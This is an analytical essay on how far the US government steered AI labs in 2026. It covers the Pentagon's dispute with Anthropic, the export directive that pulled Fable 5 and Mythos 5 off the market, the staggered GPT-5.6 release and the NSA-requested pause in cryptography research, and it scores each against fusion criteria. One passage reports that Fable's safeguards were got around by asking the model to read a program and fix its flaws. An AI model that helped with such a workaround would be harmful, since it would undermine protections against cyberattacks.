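On 10 September, Michael estimated that about 90% of classified work had moved to other companies' models and said the rest would follow by the end of the month. This was six and a half months after the break and nine days after the Pentagon's own 180-day deadline. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the move is complete. Michael did not say what the 90% measures, which could be users, software systems or computing use.

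Michael said the work on Palantir's systems had moved off Claude "months ago". That work included Maven, which helps the military analyze intelligence and find targets. Claude had reached classified networks through Palantir, so the Pentagon seems to have replaced Claude in one of its most important uses fairly quickly. Michael also said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. He had an interest in saying so, since he had led the failed negotiations and written the memo against Anthropic.

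The Pentagon depended on Claude, but only temporarily. It could not stop using Claude overnight, so Trump and Hegseth allowed six months for the change even though they called Anthropic a danger. Claude was much easier to replace than a fighter aircraft, because a new AI model can take over many of an old one's tasks through the same software. The switch was also easier because other labs, starting with OpenAI, were ready to sell on the Pentagon's terms.

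### Was Anthropic free to refuse and leave?

The evidence that Anthropic was independent of the state is strong. It rejected a direct demand from Defense Secretary Hegseth, criticized him in public and took the government to court. It went on selling Claude to businesses and consumers, and later listed on the stock market. At wartime Los Alamos, General Groves could give orders, so officials had no need to threaten anyone with a blacklist. Hegseth had to negotiate with Anthropic and then punish it, which is good evidence that he could not direct the company from within.

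However, Anthropic's survival is limited evidence of how refusal would have affected it without the courts. The government cited the company's growing revenue in spring 2026 as proof that the measures had done little damage. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had already blocked most of the measures by then. If Hegseth's ban on commerce had stayed in force, large companies such as Amazon, which supplies computing to both Anthropic and the military, might have had to choose between them. Anthropic would then have risked losing its access to computing as well as its sales to the Pentagon.

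The break was also only partial. In April Anthropic gave selected partners access to its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. News outlets reported that month that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. White House officials discussed further cooperation with Amodei on 17 April, nine days after the D.C. Circuit left the 2018-law designation in place. Anthropic could therefore refuse one kind of work and keep supplying another, as an ordinary contractor would expect to.

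Other evidence suggests that the state was not acting as an ordinary customer. An ordinary customer can stop buying and can tell its suppliers what to leave out of the products it orders, but it cannot threaten the seller with prosecution or order every other company it deals with to boycott the seller. Judge Lin made a similar distinction when she ruled that the government had used its "sovereign power" (its power to govern), not merely its power as a party to a contract.

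The surviving designation is closer to something a customer might do, because it keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon but lets those contractors use it elsewhere. The official label still damages Anthropic's reputation in a way that a lost sale would not. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. That reasoning helped the government against the free-speech claim, but it also confirms that a refusal led to the designation.

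Punishment of this kind is not fusion, since governments fine, ban and prosecute companies they do not run, and a lab that the state is trying to shut out is moving further from it. The punishment could still make other labs more obedient. Judge Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the same treatment. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry group CCIA, criticizes the uncertainty the ruling creates for contractors. If labs now accept every request because they fear a designation, the Pentagon will have gained some of the influence that comes with fusion, even though no contract or board seat shows it.

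So far there is little evidence that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic frightened other companies into accepting its terms. Fear may have influenced those that signed agreements for classified networks in May 2026, but Hegseth had said before the break with Anthropic that other suppliers had no objection to his terms. Another refusal would be better evidence. If a lab turned down a Pentagon request and lost only the work, that would show that Anthropic's treatment was an exception, perhaps a product of bad relations between Amodei and the administration.

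On balance, Anthropic was free to refuse and mostly free to leave, though partly because a judge intervened within a month. Even Thayer, who defends the designation, accepts that a company may "decline its business" with the government. The dispute supports Anthropic's low scores for 2025, but it also shows that the scores left out a great deal of pressure.

### Scores before and after the break

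The scores below cover Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency, but not a separate federal order on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

| Criterion | December 2025 | December 2026 | Main reason for the later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government say over research | 0 | 0 | Anthropic kept its terms, and the dispute gave officials no say over what it trains |
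| Custody of model weights | 1 | Unknown | The Pentagon planned to remove its classified copies by October, but who holds the weights of the agency's Mythos model is not public |
| Exclusivity | 0 | 0 | The remaining designation covers only Pentagon work, and Anthropic sells to everyone else |
| Security clearances | 0 | 0 | There is no sign that officials decide who may work on the main models |
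| State equity | 0 | 0 | There is no known US government stake |
| Joint command | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody has published who directs Anthropic's engineers at the National Security Agency |

The custody score would fall to 0 if the Pentagon confirmed that it had removed every classified copy and the National Security Agency reached Mythos only through servers that Anthropic can cut off. It would stay at 1 if the agency ran its own copy of Mythos.

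Only the exclusivity score would have been different in March. Hegseth was then trying to decide which private companies could be Anthropic's customers, which would score a 2 if the scale is read literally. That score would have been a misleading sign of fusion, because he wanted to isolate the lab, not to reserve its models for the state. It is still a useful warning, because a government that could enforce a ban on doing business with a lab could also lift it in exchange for obedience.

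## Federal orders on model releases and research

Officials can influence a lab's work without signing a contract. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market, and two White House offices persuaded OpenAI to hold back a model. By December the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked several labs to pause some research. In these cases the government was not buying anything, so a lab could not avoid the government's demands by refusing to sell.

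### Early access to new models

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models' capabilities and risks, as Decrypt's *OpenAI and Anthropic Open Up to US AI Safety Institute* reported. The institute was to get major new models before and after their public release and could suggest safety improvements, but it could not stop a release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and the labs released both.

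The Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 but kept the testing. According to the accounting firm EY, in May 2026 the administration announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to unreleased models. As long as the labs can stop sharing their models, these agreements amount to little more than voluntary inspection.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the NSA a central part in this testing. A draft would have let the government examine each model for 90 days, according to the trade publication TechTarget. The administration shelved an earlier version after White House officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with these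 steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
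4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait much longer. The threshold depends on a secret test, so a lab may not know whether its model is covered until it asks.

The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This protects labs less than it seems to, because it limits only what that section authorizes, and another clause preserves the powers departments already have under other laws. A lab also can't sue the government for breaking the order, because it creates no rights enforceable in court. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of its powers under other laws.

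### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards for general use, three days before the government acted, according to Tom's Hardware.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. The department used national security export controls, and the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026).

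Export law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also tell a single company by letter that a product needs an export license, as it did with Nvidia in 2022 over AI chips for China. It may have used the same route for the Anthropic directive, but the government had not published the directive when the law and policy site Just Security analyzed it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

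Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were American, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

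Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders can't judge the government's evidence without seeing it. But the company also said the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. If so, Anthropic cooperated with the government without any assurance that officials would let the model stay on the market.

A lab also has less legal protection against export controls than against many other government decisions, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law on challenging agencies in court. A company can still raise constitutional claims. Anthropic had won an injunction within weeks in its dispute with the Pentagon, but it could not count on winning one against export controls.

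The June reports did not say what Anthropic would have to do to get the directive lifted. Anthropic continued that line of models after the shutdown, introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

The White House's cybersecurity office and its science policy office asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The two offices mainly advise the president and have no power to license products. The voluntary process in the June executive order was not due until August.

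Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about the plan on 24 June, twelve days after Anthropic's shutdown. He called it the best way to get to a wide release as soon as possible, according to the news site The Information. OpenAI planned to start with about 20 partners, and Altman wrote in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that customers first needed government clearance.

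OpenAI was unhappy with the arrangement but expected it to be temporary, a person familiar with its thinking said in the news report *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. After technical testing and talks with officials, the company scheduled the full release for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The restriction had lasted about two weeks.

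A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that OpenAI had not received a "green light", because companies don't need permission. That is a fair description of the executive order. But if Altman's memo was accurate, a company that wanted GPT-5.6 in June had to wait until an official agreed. Tom's Hardware also cited a source who said the government had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

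OpenAI could legally have gone ahead with the release. But it had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to think that going ahead might hurt it more than waiting. It may also have shared some of the government's security concerns, so the delay doesn't prove that OpenAI was afraid. Even so, officials were able to change the release of a main product without using any legal power.

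### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA's request affected research as well as releases. Modern encryption relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the government said on 2 December that the weaknesses "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

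The New York Times reported that the NSA had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

Accounts of what the labs did next differ. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused their work. Anthropic's had been on hold since October, and Google's had effectively stopped in November. VandeHei (2026) reports in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether every lab had complied.

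The Reuters sources gave dates and none of the companies denied the pause, so the labs probably paused at least some of the work. They may not have stopped all of it, since Anthropic published new results on lattice cryptography, a basis for newer encryption methods, on 30 November. But Anthropic could have finished that work before the pause began.

#### The labs' statement and Goldwasser's objection

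In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The two labs defended the research itself, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure of weaknesses in systems in use. But she distinguishes this from slowing discovery, because cryptographers trust a system only after many experts have tried and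 failed to break it. She also doubts that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is common among cryptographers.

The case for a pause is that a discovery cannot leak if nobody has made it. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The labs had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Moving to new encryption takes time, and even Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

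That is a reasonable case for a short pause but a weak one for a long pause. One Reuters source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A general lead in AI may differ from a lead in cryptography, but Goldwasser's objection becomes stronger the longer the pause lasts.

#### The rules under discussion

According to the Reuters report, the NSA has shared proposals that go further than a pause. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and labs would limit what commercial users could find. The NSA might also require a first look at any significant code-breaking result. It was unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

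The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. If it did so, labs would need exemptions for their foreign researchers or have to leave the work to American staff. One source warned that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results.

Giving the NSA a first look would also create a conflict of interest, because the agency breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. If it learned of a weakness before the public did, it could exploit the weakness for a time instead of helping everyone fix it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the government was nationalizing AI-enabled encryption research and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." His point about math is essentially Goldwasser's, but his claim of nationalization goes too far, since the labs still own their models and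 run almost all their other research.

### Does a request count as say over research?

Officials may have a real say over research even when a lab can decline their requests. The scale gives this a score of 1, but only if their say is ongoing, so a single phone call would not be enough. The talks on cryptography, however, had gone on since the summer and by December included proposals for permanent rules.

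Telling influence from agreement is harder. If a lab's own security team wanted to stop the work anyway, the NSA's request changed nothing. But in a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed the argument against slowing such research while, by most accounts, they were slowing it. This suggests they were following the government's judgment and not only their own. The GPT-5.6 case is similar, because OpenAI told the public that a staggered release was not its preference.

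In a podcast broadcast later, on 6 December, Altman said that who may see sensitive cryptography work is "the kind of decision that the government correctly has decided they get to make". By his account, the NSA's request was close to an instruction. But Altman was defending a policy his company had apparently already accepted, and he may have wanted to keep good relations with the officials who made it.

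In 1981 a study group recommended that American cryptographers send their papers to the NSA for review before publication. Some did and others ignored the recommendation, which made it more clearly voluntary than the 2026 request to AI labs. No lab is publicly known to have refused the 2026 request, so outsiders can't tell what would happen to one that did.

The research clauses in the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements raised the same question, but no lab is known to have changed its plans because of them. Labs do appear to have changed their plans in the cryptography pause. The pause also concerns research that the labs started themselves, which a customer would not normally expect to be able to stop.

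### Regulation and direction

The state can control companies through regulation, which binds every firm in an industry by public rule, or through direction, which it gives privately to one firm or a few. A requirement that every developer test its models for certain dangers would be regulation, while an official who calls one developer and asks it to delay its next model is giving direction.

However, the number of firms affected can be misleading. The Food and Drug Administration approves drugs one at a time and can refuse a single company, but this is ordinary regulation because Congress set the standard in advance, the standard applies to every drugmaker, and a company that is refused gets reasons and can go to court. A better test is whether a lab's lawyers could have worked out before a launch what officials would allow, which they apparently could not do with Fable 5.

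| Measure | Who it affects | Are the terms public? | Could a lab decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements of 2024 | The labs that signed | In outline | Yes |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Any developer that takes part | Yes, except for the secret test | Yes |
| Fable and Mythos directive | Anthropic | Only through Anthropic's account | No |
| GPT-5.6 request | OpenAI | Only through reports and OpenAI's account | Legally yes, at an unknown cost |
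| Cryptography request | Anthropic, OpenAI and reportedly Google | Only through news reports | Apparently yes, at an unknown cost |

The Fable directive came from a regulator with legal powers, but the government used those powers against a single company under an unpublished order, so in practice it was direction rather than regulation. Anthropic drew much the same distinction in its response, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but asking for a transparent, fair process set by law and based on technical facts.

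Officials have a good reason to keep some of their instructions to labs private. A public rule against studying a particular encryption method would show hostile governments where to look for a weakness. VandeHei compares the NSA's hidden review of unreleased models to a "secret regulatory regime" but calls the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking". Congress could still publish the procedure, including who may order a pause, how long it can last and who hears an appeal, without revealing the weakness that prompted the order.

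The difference between regulating a lab and directing it matters for fusion because a regulated lab can follow the rules and make its other decisions alone, while a directed lab has to keep asking what officials want. Those officials can change their minds without changing a law.

### Should release authority be a seventh criterion?

There is a good case for making release authority a seventh criterion. It is central to the Cairo Review essay's claim about authority, and officials could use it without any company selling anything to the Pentagon. It currently falls under exclusivity, which usually concerns weaker evidence, such as whether an agency depends on one supplier.

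Even so, a seventh criterion would do more harm than good. When officials approved GPT-5.6 customers one by one, they decided both when the model came out and who could use it, so scoring those separately would count one decision twice. A criterion based on release approval alone would also make every drugmaker look fused with the state, because new drugs need government approval before they can be sold.

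Government authority over model releases should stay under exclusivity, and it should count for more when officials decide case by case. A lab that needs an official's approval for each release has lost part of its control over its main product, whereas selling to only one agency may just mean that a lab has few customers.

### Scores for control outside contracts

The scores below exclude the labs' defense contracts.

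| Criterion | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Both, December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government say over research | 0 | 0 | 1 | The labs apparently paused cryptography research at the NSA's request |
| Custody of model weights | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody has published whether government testers hold copies or use the labs' servers |
| Exclusivity | 2 | 2 | At least 1 | In June officials decided who could use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6; in December the NSA reportedly still slowed some releases |
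| Security clearances | 1 | 0 | 0 | The directive kept Anthropic's foreign staff from using its best models; the NSA's clearance rule is only a proposal |
| State equity | 0 | 0 | 0 | There is no known US government stake |
| Joint command | 0 | 0 | Unknown | Labs carried out the June measures themselves; nobody has confirmed whether the NSA-coordinated research teams exist |

The December research score indicates partial fusion. It is no higher because cryptography is a small part of what these labs study, and no official is known to have stopped a training run. If the NSA stopped a training run because the model was becoming too good at breaking codes, the score would rise to 2.

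Exclusivity in December is harder to score. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which would justify a 2 if those decisions were binding. But he names no sources or models, and the White House says labs don't need permission. If a lab released a model over the NSA's objection and wasn't punished, that would support the White House's account.

Anthropic's clearance score for June is based on a slightly loose reading of the criterion, since the directive depended on citizenship and not on a clearance. It had the same effect on the company's foreign researchers as a clearance requirement, because officials barred them from using its main models, including for civilian work.
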